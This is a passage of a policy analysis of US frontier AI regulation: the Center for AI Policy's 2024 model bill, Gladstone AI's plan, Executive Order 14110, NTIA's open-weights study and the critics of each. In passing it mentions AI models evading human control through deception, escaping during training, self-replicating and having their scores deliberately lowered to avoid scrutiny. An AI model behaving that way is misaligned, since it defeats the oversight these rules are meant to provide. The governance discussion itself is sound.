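6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This puts the model in the medium tier, so the company registers its plan before training starts. It tells FAISA who will train the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they will use. It also has to give the model's final scores on benchmarks that the agency selects. Zvi found this strange, since nobody has final scores before training, but the drafters presumably wanted a forecast.

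The company then tests the model every month. If the model reaches 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, the company must stop training and report the result, because the model is now high-concern and needs permits.

The group's 2023 first draft put every model over its thresholds under the licensing authority. In the 2024 bill, crossing the compute threshold only triggers registration and testing, which is how supporters of compute thresholds said to use them. Zvi still thought 10^24 FLOP was too low.

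Stopping in the middle of a run could be expensive. On 10,000 A100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, the company's whole training run would take about 56 days and cost roughly $27 million at $2 per chip-hour. FAISA would have 60 days to decide on an application. If the company left its rented chips idle for that long, it would pay another $29 million, more than doubling its bill. A company that expected to cross the threshold would surely apply in advance or use the chips for something else, but small developers would find it harder to plan around the delay. The monthly tests would also happen only once or twice in a 56-day run, so a model could get well past 80% before anybody checked.

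A model could have been classed as high-concern through benchmarks or by being close to the best of its time. The second route would have applied even if no one had found a dangerous capability in the model, because the drafters thought that such models "pose important threats that are not yet fully understood". An open model that caught up with the leading closed models would have needed permits for that reason alone.

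The bill softened all this in two ways that Larsen had promised his critics in 2023. A grandfather clause protected existing systems, and developers of specialised tools could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples of such tools include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Zvi thought purpose was the wrong criterion for the list, because a system's danger depends on what it can do and developers can misdescribe its purpose.

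### Four permits and a score

A high-concern model needs separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment. The hardware permit covers one particular collection of chips, the training permit covers one system, and the weights permit lets its holder possess one set of weights. The deployment permit covers the final version of the model for a specific set of users, and the company must reapply if it substantially changes the model or the set of users.

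The company must also apply again if it wants "to add additional features" that its training permit didn't include. Zvi could not tell what counted as a feature. He asked Google's Gemini, whose speculative answer was that a new button for clearing the chat history might count but a change that made the model faster might not, though the speed change seems more relevant to safety.

FAISA would score each application against rubrics, which are lists of things to consider. For hardware, the agency would look at whether the company knows its customers and protects its machines from hackers and thieves. The training rubric is more demanding and requires the company to state the maximum capabilities it intends, explain why they are safe, and offer a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop during the run. The company also needs a plan for what to do if the theory is wrong, up to a full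 halt, and protection against the model escaping during training.

Nobody in 2024 could predict capabilities reliably, as Anderljung and colleagues had stressed. But the rubrics don't specify how good a prediction must be, because the bill has no passing score. FAISA would write the scoring rules and update them at least once a year. It would also have to consider the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Zvi, who supported most of the bill, was uncomfortable with this clause because a government could use it to deny a permit to a company it disliked, such as one of Elon Musk's, or to shut out newcomers. He would have preferred more hard requirements and fewer things to score.

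Three human officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would decide each case. FAISA would choose them at random for each application and give them private technical evaluators to help. The judges could approve the application, ask for revisions, attach conditions or refuse. Conditions could include outside audits, attempts by hired hackers to break into the company's systems, limits on compute, and compulsory insurance.

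A company whose application was rejected could go to a fixed appeals board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Zvi thought this was backwards because criminal defendants get appeals to avoid the worst mistake, punishing an innocent person, whereas here the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous model, and the company gets several attempts at approval. He suggested easier requirements with fewer retries. But when a panel has so much discretion, appeals are the applicant's main protection against an arbitrary decision, and it would be hard to remove them without first making the criteria much clearer.

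### Liability, prison and emergency powers

A developer whose model caused harm would face strict liability, with an exception for honest error, and possibly punitive damages. Both the government and private parties could sue. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Developers could not argue in their defence that the model was open source, or that nobody could have foreseen that it would be misaligned, with goals that differed from what people wanted. So if a stranger fine-tuned an open model and used it in an attack, the victims might be able to collect from the original developer. Zvi supported liability in principle but thought these terms were about as strict as they could sanely be.

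The most serious offences carry 10 to 25 years in prison. They include defying an emergency order, training a model after FAISA has refused a permit, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, and knowingly lying on an application. Lesser offences carry six months to a year. One of these is using or improving a frontier model without a permit, so a company that never applied would risk much less than one that applied, was refused and went ahead. Zvi pointed out this bad incentive. He also thought that lowering a model's benchmark scores to escape scrutiny, another lesser offence, should be a felony.

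The proposals 1a3orn had quoted contained no criminal penalties, but this bill could have applied them to users of open models. Someone who downloaded a future high-concern model and fine-tuned it at home without a permit would apparently have committed a misdemeanour. The grandfather clause would have protected people using older models.

The hardware rules would also have applied to individuals. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He described a registry of high-performance AI chips that would make it a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the right form.

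In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI development. An emergency declaration would last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. Chilson quoted provisions that would let guards remove people from buildings and take control of equipment. He added that the administrator alone could shut the frontier industry down for six months. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that these powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe oversaw the bill's drafting and was probably right about the two-month limit, but that is still a long time for one official to be able to close an industry.

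Zvi disliked emergency powers but couldn't see an alternative. He thought that if a president believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe, waiting for Congress to pass a law would be absurd, and he suspected that a president would act without one. He preferred a power written into law to an improvised one. This is a decent argument for some emergency power, though it doesn't settle how long that power should last or whether an administrator should be able to use it alone.

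### Could anyone publish a high-concern model's weights?

The bill does not forbid open release. It exempts open-source applicants from fees and requires FAISA to decide their applications by "fairly considering both the risks and benefits associated with open source frontier AI systems". The clause mentions the risk that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model, and the value of voluntary and transparent development. It also bars automatic decisions, so a panel would have to go through every rubric before refusing an application.

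But the rubrics for deployment make approval very unlikely. Suppose the company from the earlier example wants to post its high-concern model for anyone to download:

| What the panel considers | How a downloadable model does |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions | Fails, because users can remove its training by fine-tuning |
| A plan for traceability | Fails, because people can copy the file without telling anyone |
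| A plan to prevent use in places without adequate AI safety laws | Fails, because people can download it anywhere |
| A plan to stop fine-tuning, plug-ins and other changes from adding risk | Fails, because the company has no control over changes |
| A plan to monitor the model and shut it down if necessary | Fails, because copies run on other people's machines |
| The danger that it speeds up AI development, or survives and spreads by itself | Depends on the model |
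| The danger of direct catastrophe, such as biological weapons or hacking | Depends on the model |

The bill splits one of the last two considerations in two, making eight in all. Zvi concluded that an open model "utterly" fails five of them. He wrote that a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period" if anyone takes the rubrics seriously. He did not mean this as a complaint, since he thought any reasonable set of safety requirements for dangerous models would have the same result. He considered the clause about weighing benefits a rather laughable attempt to avoid saying so.

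A public release would also conflict with the rubric for the weights permit, which covers knowing who the customers are, preventing theft, and limiting access to people who hold the proper permits. Anyone who downloads a model possesses its weights, so the release would give them to thousands of people without permits. Even a panel that was lenient about deployment would have to overlook this conflict as well.

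This seems to amount to a ban in practice, with one possible exception. Some models would be high-concern only because they were near the frontier, and tests might show that they were no more dangerous than models already available. Such a model could do well on the last two considerations. Because the bill has no passing score, a panel that gave those considerations enough weight could lawfully approve the model. But no company could count on this when deciding whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on an open model.

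Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to track all their users and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, citing the exemption from fees and the duty to apply the rules fairly. He was right that most open-source projects would not have had to do this, because most would never have been high-concern. But his reply didn't address the high-concern models in dispute, since a fee exemption would do little for a developer who couldn't get a permit.

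Zvi expected advocates of open weights to oppose the bill whatever its terms. He named the investor Marc Andreessen, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and said no compromise could win them over and still achieve the bill's aims. He asked open-weights advocates for another way to achieve those aims and said none had offered one.

### The objections of April 2024

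Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order or permit system that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards, and American courts are very suspicious of them. Zvi answered that Cato says things like this about every bill, and he wished critics would distinguish what is plainly unconstitutional from what is only doubtful. His complaint about think tanks may be fair, but it doesn't answer Duffield's legal objection.

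A better answer came later from people on the safety side, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*. Scher works at MIRI, which wants frontier development to stop. They concluded that restricting open release or API access would indeed be an administrative prior restraint, but also that the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms and probably does not cover its weights. If they are right, Duffield had a serious argument about parts of the bill, but "abjectly unconstitutional" was too strong for a rule about who may hold model weights.

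Chilson objected mainly to how much freedom the bill gave the agency. He called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career, and as evidence he posted the section on rulemaking, which contained several unusual provisions.

One provision would let FAISA skip the usual 60-day wait for Congress to review a major new rule if the delay would leave a major security risk in place. Zvi found this reasonable because Congress could still overturn the rule later.

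Another provision would have made it easier for FAISA to reissue rules that Congress had rejected. An agency normally can't reissue a rejected rule in "substantially the same" form, but the bill would have counted a rule as different if FAISA changed one important threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a rule that started at 10^25 FLOP, for example, FAISA could reissue it with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10^24. Zvi agreed with Chilson on this point and wanted the provision removed outright.

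The bill also tried to protect FAISA from the courts. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great political or economic importance. The bill gave that permission in advance and required courts to interpret the agency's powers broadly. When FAISA made a definition or scoring rule stricter, a court could weaken it only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the law. Chilson noted that loosening a rule would be harder than tightening one. Zvi defended broad powers because he doubted that Congress could keep up with AI, but he had reservations about the limits on judges. He also wanted the yearly review of thresholds to cover whether they were still necessary as well as whether they were strict enough.

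I think Chilson's objection is the strongest of the three, if we read "authoritarian" as a claim about missing checks. Broad discretion, protection from courts and a bias towards stricter rules might each be defensible alone, but together they would have made an early mistake by FAISA very hard to correct.

The last big objection concerned the severability clause, which sets out what courts should do with the rest of a law if they find part of it unconstitutional. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, said the clause almost literally declared AI too scary for the constitution to apply. The text is milder than that, and would have courts keep the rest of the law in force unless doing so would increase major security risks. If striking out a provision would leave the law ineffective, "the Courts should amend that portion of the Act" to reduce those risks as far as the constitution permits.

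Zvi had skipped the clause, assuming it was standard. After reading it, he decided it was good law, because a court follows the legislature's intent better by repairing a provision than by deleting it. He acknowledged that American courts don't repair provisions by default and that he might have misunderstood the position. So Mittelsteadt was wrong that the clause put the law above the constitution, but it would have had judges do some of the legislature's work.

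Readers disagreed about how competently the bill was written. Jeremiah Johnson called it so inept that it would set back the cause of regulation. Zvi gave it, without sharing his own opinion, to an acquaintance with experience of political campaigns outside AI, who called it professionally drafted and "a very good v1". The acquaintance's main criticism was that an existing agency could have done the job with less trouble. Jules Robins, the only other person who took up Zvi's public request to read the bill, liked it but worried that it might be too weak, because developers might learn to train frontier models on scattered ordinary computers, which hardware monitoring would miss, and a model trained for a narrow purpose might pick up broad abilities.

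Chilson also wrote that the bill would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe replied that it explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather models. The fast track falls between these two descriptions, because it would have required a short form instead of a full application.

The bill never became law. It still had no sponsor when Chilson's article appeared, after California's Senate had passed a different AI safety bill, SB 1047. By July the Center for AI Policy was asking for less. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) sought agreement on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, and cited the election and a short congressional calendar as obstacles to major legislation. In April 2025 the group redrafted the bill to rely more on private auditors. In an appeal for funds that year, Green-Lowe called the model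 legislation a "proof of concept" and the most important document the group had written. He said neither Congress nor any other organisation had produced anything as comprehensive.

### Gladstone AI's action plan

A month before the Center for AI Policy announced its bill, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended an agency with the same name as the one in the bill. The State Department commissioned the four-person firm's work in November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm talked to more than 200 people in AI companies, governments and security, and published its report on 11 March 2024.

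Gladstone's plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), proposed to start with measures that the president could take without Congress, including interim safety rules for advanced AI developers and controls on the supply chain for AI chips. Congress would then establish criminal and civil liability, define emergency powers, and create a Frontier AI Systems Administration that could make rules and issue licences. The plan closely resembles the model bill on these points. The Center for AI Policy noted the similarity in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a page dated the day the plan came out, but added that it did not agree with everything in the plan's 284 pages.

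The model bill starts from a compute figure to set its thresholds, while Gladstone starts from a "breakout" time, which is how long someone would need to train from scratch a model as good as the current best. In Gladstone's example, regulators aim for a breakout time of 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions, and then work out which controls would produce that delay.

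Training GPT-4 in 18 months would take roughly 3,600 A100s running at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the model required 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so a developer would need about 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second. Regulators would have to stop anyone from secretly getting that many chips, and the worst-case assumptions would presumably lower the number, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer chips. The advantage of this method is that the delay has a purpose, which is to give governments time to respond. The disadvantage is that the permitted amount of computing keeps shrinking as algorithms improve, which would eventually affect people with no interest in frontier models.

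Harris and colleagues treated open models as a security problem. They listed the spread of AI technology, "particularly in the case of open-access AI models", as one reason a single approach would not be enough. Their proposals were also more international than the model bill, with an international agency to check compliance and an agreement with allies to control the chip supply chain. They accepted that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that excessive regulation could harm innovation.

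A commenter on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* expected chip makers to lobby hard against compute limits, since Intel and others were investing heavily in new factories. The companies would ask how anyone knew that a given number of FLOP was dangerous, and would demand to see a model that was too dangerous to control, which nobody could show them in 2024.

The plan was not government policy. Its first page states that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. But the department's funding gave the plan more authority than a think-tank paper, and headlines could easily make it sound like policy. Congress did not create the agency.

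### A Narrow Path

In October 2024, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) set out a plan with a much more ambitious goal. Its first phase aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years, whereas the model bill would have let companies build very capable systems if they could satisfy a panel. Countries would start with new domestic laws and institutions, then build an international system strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Only after that would they work towards transformative AI under human control. Miotti, who founded and directs the campaign group ControlAI, had argued for a compute cap in 2023.

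With a goal like that, permits serve to keep development below a limit. A developer could not make superintelligence acceptable by improving its safety plan, because the authors do not think anyone yet knows how to control it. The model bill could have had a similar effect in its highest tier. FAISA would have considered whether there were mathematical proofs that a system was aligned, and whether the system was "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi expected no system powerful enough for that tier to qualify soon.

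No government has adopted *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI also wrote a brief for the United States, which proposes a regulator with three kinds of licence, starting with one for training any model above 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is ten times the level at which Miotti and Wasil wanted to ban development outright in 2023.

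## How much lighter was the 2023 US executive order, and who objected to it?

Congress passed none of the licensing proposals, but the federal government adopted a compute threshold. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, a little over five months before the Center for AI Policy released its model bill. The order is about 20,000 words long and covers subjects including visas and civil rights. The dispute over frontier models concerned section 4.2, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and section 4.6, which ordered a study of open weights. Neither section required a licence or restricted what anyone could publish.

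### What developers had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards.

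The order also set compute thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Secretary chose better technical conditions. The thresholds covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The order counted both integer operations and floating-point operations of any precision, which avoided the drafting error in Miotti's treaty.

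A covered company had to describe its current and planned training runs, say who held the weights, and explain how it protected both from attackers. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, among other things, but the order did not require them to run any tests.

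A separate duty applied to anyone, including individuals, who had a computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 320,000 of the A100 chips on which Meta trained Llama 2. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

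All of these are duties to inform the government. A company that planned to post its weights online could have reported that it would not protect them, and the order gave officials no power to stop it. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the same answer would have led officials to reject the company's application.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act to require the reports. The Act is a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order names no penalty, but the Act makes it a crime to wilfully withhold information required under it, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

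No open-weight model reached the general threshold while the order was in force. When Biden signed it, the largest open training run was Falcon 180B's, which had used about 4% of the threshold amount of compute. Llama 3.1 405B later reached 38%. Closed models are harder to assess because the leading companies don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 20% of the threshold amount. The model most likely to have crossed the threshold is xAI's Grok 3, whose main training run ended in early January 2025, a couple of weeks before the order ended. Companies also had to report planned runs, so some probably owed reports on models they had not yet trained.

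### The order beside the safety groups' proposals

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Effect on open release | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None, but orders a study | Up to a year in prison for wilful refusal, under the Defense Production Act |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 comment | 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | Get a licence | Hard to reconcile with likely licence conditions | None in the terms that 1a3orn quoted |
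| The Future Society, top tier | 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU | Monitor the model and be able to shut it down | Impossible in practice | None in the terms that 1a3orn quoted |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | 10^24 FLOP to register; 80% on a listed benchmark, or closeness to the frontier, for permits | Register and test monthly, then get four kinds of permit | Very unlikely to get approval in the high-concern tier | Up to 25 years in prison for the worst offences |
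| PauseAI | 1 billion parameters, with an upper limit of 10^25 FLOP | Get approval; no training over the upper limit without guaranteed safety | Needs approval | Liability for crimes that users commit |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 FLOP, with a ban above 10^24 | Accept regulation, then stop | Forbidden above the ban, as is possession | Left to each country |

The order required less of developers than any of the proposals did. Its general threshold was a thousand times higher than those proposed by the Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, and a company that crossed it had only to file paperwork with the government. Only the order's biological threshold was as low as theirs, and it did not apply to chatbots. The penalties are harder to compare because 1a3orn quoted none for those two proposals.

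But the order partly resembled the case for licensing. Anderljung and colleagues had also used 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold and given similar examples of danger, and they had called for safety standards, reporting and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. The order required reporting and told NIST to write voluntary guidelines. A reader of their paper could reasonably have seen the order as the first half of the same plan, although the order did not commit the government to the rest. California legislators later used the 10^26 figure in a bill with more demanding duties.

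### The letter to President Biden

Four days after Biden signed the order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him an open letter objecting to it. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter, as did Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. Stars and Stripes (2023) also named the heads of the start-ups Replit and Mistral as signatories, along with Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

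According to Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, the signatories objected that the order used the term "dual-use foundation model" so broadly and vaguely that small companies would face unduly burdensome reporting requirements. They also offered to discuss rules that would leave room for open-source AI. Le agreed and added that start-ups rarely have a compliance team.

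This was wrong about the order as it stood in November 2023, because a small company could not have afforded a training run large enough to cross the threshold. On A100s running at 40% of their peak, 10^26 operations take about 223 million chip-hours, or $445 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips would have lowered the cost, but the run would still have been far too expensive for a typical start-up, and any company that could afford it could also afford the paperwork.

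The complaint makes more sense as a worry about later changes. The Commerce Secretary could redefine the technical conditions at any time without asking Congress. The order's definition starts at tens of billions of parameters, a size that Llama 2 70B had already reached. A model that size would still have needed dangerous capabilities to qualify, but the definition includes models that "could be easily modified" to have them, which gives officials wide discretion. The signatories would have had a stronger case if they had objected to the power to change the threshold.

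The letter also falsely claimed that recent advances had solved a problem safety advocates often raise, which is that AI models are black boxes because nobody can fully explain how they reach their conclusions. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, repeated the claim a month later in a statement to a Senate forum. Casado (2023) wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that recent advances "have now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models". He and Carmack both later admitted that the claim was false. Casado had used it to argue that people can check open models for flaws as they check ordinary software, which Seger and colleagues had doubted.

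In November, Casado told reporters that the executive order's reporting duty would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Within about a month, Casado raised a separate objection to licensing in a Senate statement that did not name the order. Casado warned against "prohibiting or inhibiting" open source and argued that calls for licensing would lead to rules that large companies could exploit to push out start-ups.

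Casado also told reporters in November that most AI engineers and founders had been watching the debate from afar, and that the order showed them regulation could come sooner than they had expected. This is the opinion of one organiser, who had an interest in making the opposition look large, but it is evidence from the time that the order itself alarmed people, including some who may never have heard of the Center for AI Safety's thresholds. Nearly two years later, the summary of *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast by Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), still listed "executive orders that chilled innovation" among the mistakes of the period. Since no open model ever crossed the general threshold, any chill must have come mostly from what people expected the government to do next.

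### Other objections, and fears of a licence

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, objected to the order's reporting requirements and to the licensing that might follow. In a CNBC interview reprinted in Newsio's *Biden's AI order didn't go far enough to address fairness* (2023), Ng was "quite concerned about the reporting requirements for models over a certain size" and "very worried" that exaggerated dangers would lead to "reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source". Two weeks later, in the letter *Cyberattack strikes OpenAI, actors reach accord on AI*, Ng (2023) argued that governments should regulate applications, such as medical devices, rather than the underlying models. By that standard, a reporting requirement is a mistake even without licensing, because it applies to the model. In that letter, though,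 Ng's complaint about onerous reporting was about the EU's AI Act.

The fear of licensing had some basis. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had called for it in a published framework, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress he supported licensing by an independent body. Some press coverage probably made the order sound stricter than it was. Stars and Stripes described it as a plan for "testing and approval guidelines for AI models", but section 4.2 has no approval step.

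Several critics thought the large companies had shaped the order for their own benefit. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Horowitz told Axios, in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". This is a serious argument against licences, which rich companies can get more easily than poor ones, but a much weaker one against a reporting duty that only the richest companies could trigger. The order's approach to open source did not favour anyone yet, because it only asked for comments and a report.

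The large companies' own trade associations also complained. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said the order put any AI investment "at risk of being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats", according to FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*. The order's reporting section gave officials no such power. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the order's short, overlapping deadlines would leave agencies too little time to consult. The Software & Information Industry Association, which represents Adobe, Apple and Google, gave the order "top-level support" but thought some of its requirements did not match the risks. These complaints don't disprove regulatory capture, since companies can praise a rule in public while their lobbyists fight it, but they make the order an odd example of it.

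Other critics cared more about the president's authority. In March 2024, Chilson told a House committee that the order's most important fault was imposing new burdens without authorisation from Congress (*Chilson Testimony*, 2024). Chilson attacked the Center for AI Policy's bill the following month. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also examined Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to require reports on AI. The objection about authority did not concern open weights, and it would have disappeared if Congress had passed the same requirement as a law.

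### Those who welcomed it

FedScoop reported that AI experts and government leaders had mostly welcomed the order. Some of them later defended open models. The day after the signing, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani published *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, which sorted the AI policies that could affect openness into six categories. They found that the order included something from every category except licensing and liability. They considered those two the most hostile to open release, so they called the order good news on balance.

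Narayanan and colleagues doubted that the compute threshold, or any other criterion set in advance, could predict how risky a particular model would be. They noted that someone could cheaply fine-tune a released model into something very different without having to report it, and that some developers might stop training just below the threshold. But they thought the reports could give the government a better overall picture of the risks, and that the register was "not a deal breaker" for open models, all of which were far too small to be on it.

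They supported the order but, like Ng, also feared that the register "might be a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements". They opposed licensing itself because training keeps getting cheaper, so keeping a given capability out of the wrong hands would require ever more intrusive government surveillance.

One of their reassurances was a little too strong. They pointed out that the order never mentions artificial general intelligence or existential risk, which people often use to justify licences. But one of the three dangers in the order's definition is a model that evades human control through deception, which is the danger that worries safety advocates most.

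The order's other supporters included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. In *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, she praised its attention to labour, civil rights, privacy and competition, and wanted strong enforcement. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, told FedScoop that the order was good but would be hard to implement. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published the same week, made a general case for openness.

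### The study of open weights

Section 4.6 of the order says that publishing the weights of a dual-use foundation model can greatly help innovation but can also create "substantial security risks", for example because people can remove the safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations. These could have included restrictions, since the consultation covered voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

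NTIA, which had received the Center for AI Safety's licensing proposal in 2023, did this work. In February it published its request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It took comments until 27 March and received more than 300. Many of the arguments concerned models that did not exist yet, which is partly why the comments can't simply be counted as for or against. MIRI, for example, mainly wanted to discourage the open release of later systems.

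Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) drafted a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose signatories included civil society groups and academics. The Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency* describes it as a plea for "great caution" in deciding whether and how to regulate the publication of open models. In a separate comment, CDT (2024) warned that a wrong decision could lose substantial benefits and leave critical safety issues under-addressed.

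The footnotes to the joint letter, *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), help explain why these groups took the consultation so seriously. They cite a magazine report from October 2023 that the Commerce Department was considering a "blockade" on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. They also quote Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce official, who said in December that a team was discussing what to do about large language models. Ng had made a similar observation in November, describing an American faction that would slow open source to keep it from the country's adversaries. The fear of losing open weights therefore came from national security policy as well as from the safety groups' proposals. When the department restricted exports of model weights in January 2025, it exempted those that developers had published.

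Chilson's employer, the Abundance Institute, relied more on the record of open-source software. Its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) cited an industry study that found open-source code in 96% of the code bases examined, and in all of those from aerospace, aviation, automotive, transportation and logistics. This is good evidence that open code can be reliable enough for industries where failures kill people. It is weaker evidence about model weights, for the reasons Seger and colleagues gave.

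NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. In the chapter *Policy approaches recommendations*, the agency compared restricting weights, monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, advising the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time", but to collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it and be ready to act on specific dangers.

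The agency chose this mainly because it was uncertain. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that even with perfect forecasts of model performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", and admitted to having "relatively little insight" into future open models. Supporters of openness got the result they had asked for, and the Open Technology Institute welcomed the report the same day in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024). But the agency hadn't found that open release would stay safe, and the headline of O'Brien (2024), *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*, included the qualifier "for now at least". An opponent who expected eventual restrictions could have read the report as a postponement.

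### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with other executive actions he called harmful. In the less than 15 months it was in force, the government did not use it to require a licence for any model or to stop anyone from publishing weights. Trump signed a new order on advanced AI in June 2026 that sets some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It encourages companies to give the government 30 days of access to leading models before release, but Defense One (2026) reported that it forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance.

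## When did open-source developers turn against these proposals, and what did they cite?

Open-source groups were already lobbying against European Union AI rules in April 2023, four months before the Center for AI Policy launched. The think tank Open Future and seven other organisations sent the *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) to the members of the European Parliament who were steering the AI Act. The seven included GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and studies open models. The draft Act exempted most open-source AI, but not general-purpose systems. The groups wanted these systems exempted too, unless someone used them commercially or in a high-risk setting.

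OpenAI made licensing a prominent idea in the United States in May 2023, when its head, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Altman said the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers, but the request came from the company with the best model.

1a3orn was also writing against regulation by early July. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of very short stories in which heavy regulation makes a catastrophe more likely. 1a3orn didn't expect them all to come true, and wrote some to be mutually exclusive. 1a3orn argued that anyone proposing a policy should look for its downsides, and that people who treat critics as opponents are doing something close to propaganda.

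### Howard's essay

On 10 July, Howard (2023) published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the fullest early attack on licensing. It began as a review to find weaknesses in *Frontier AI Regulation* before publication. Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI gave him early drafts, and Yo Shavit, another contributor to the paper, helped him strengthen his criticism. Howard widened the review to cover the EU's AI Act after the European Parliament added rules on foundation models to the bill. He also pointed out that many of the paper's contributors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

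Howard begins by claiming that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as nobody can build a computer that is unable to send a blackmail threat. If the law demands a guarantee of safety, developers can comply only by keeping the model to themselves and offering the public a narrow service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

Howard is right that guarantees are impossible, but Anderljung and colleagues were worried about a short list of catastrophic abilities and didn't expect to prevent every misuse. A regulator could let a developer publish the weights of a model that is good at writing blackmail letters but useless for designing a pathogen. Howard answers that people can fine-tune an open model for new tasks, so it can never offer the same assurance as a closed model with identical training. That is true, but Seger and colleagues noted that adding a dangerous skill takes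 more expertise and data than removing a refusal. Howard's argument is most convincing for models that already nearly have the dangerous skill.

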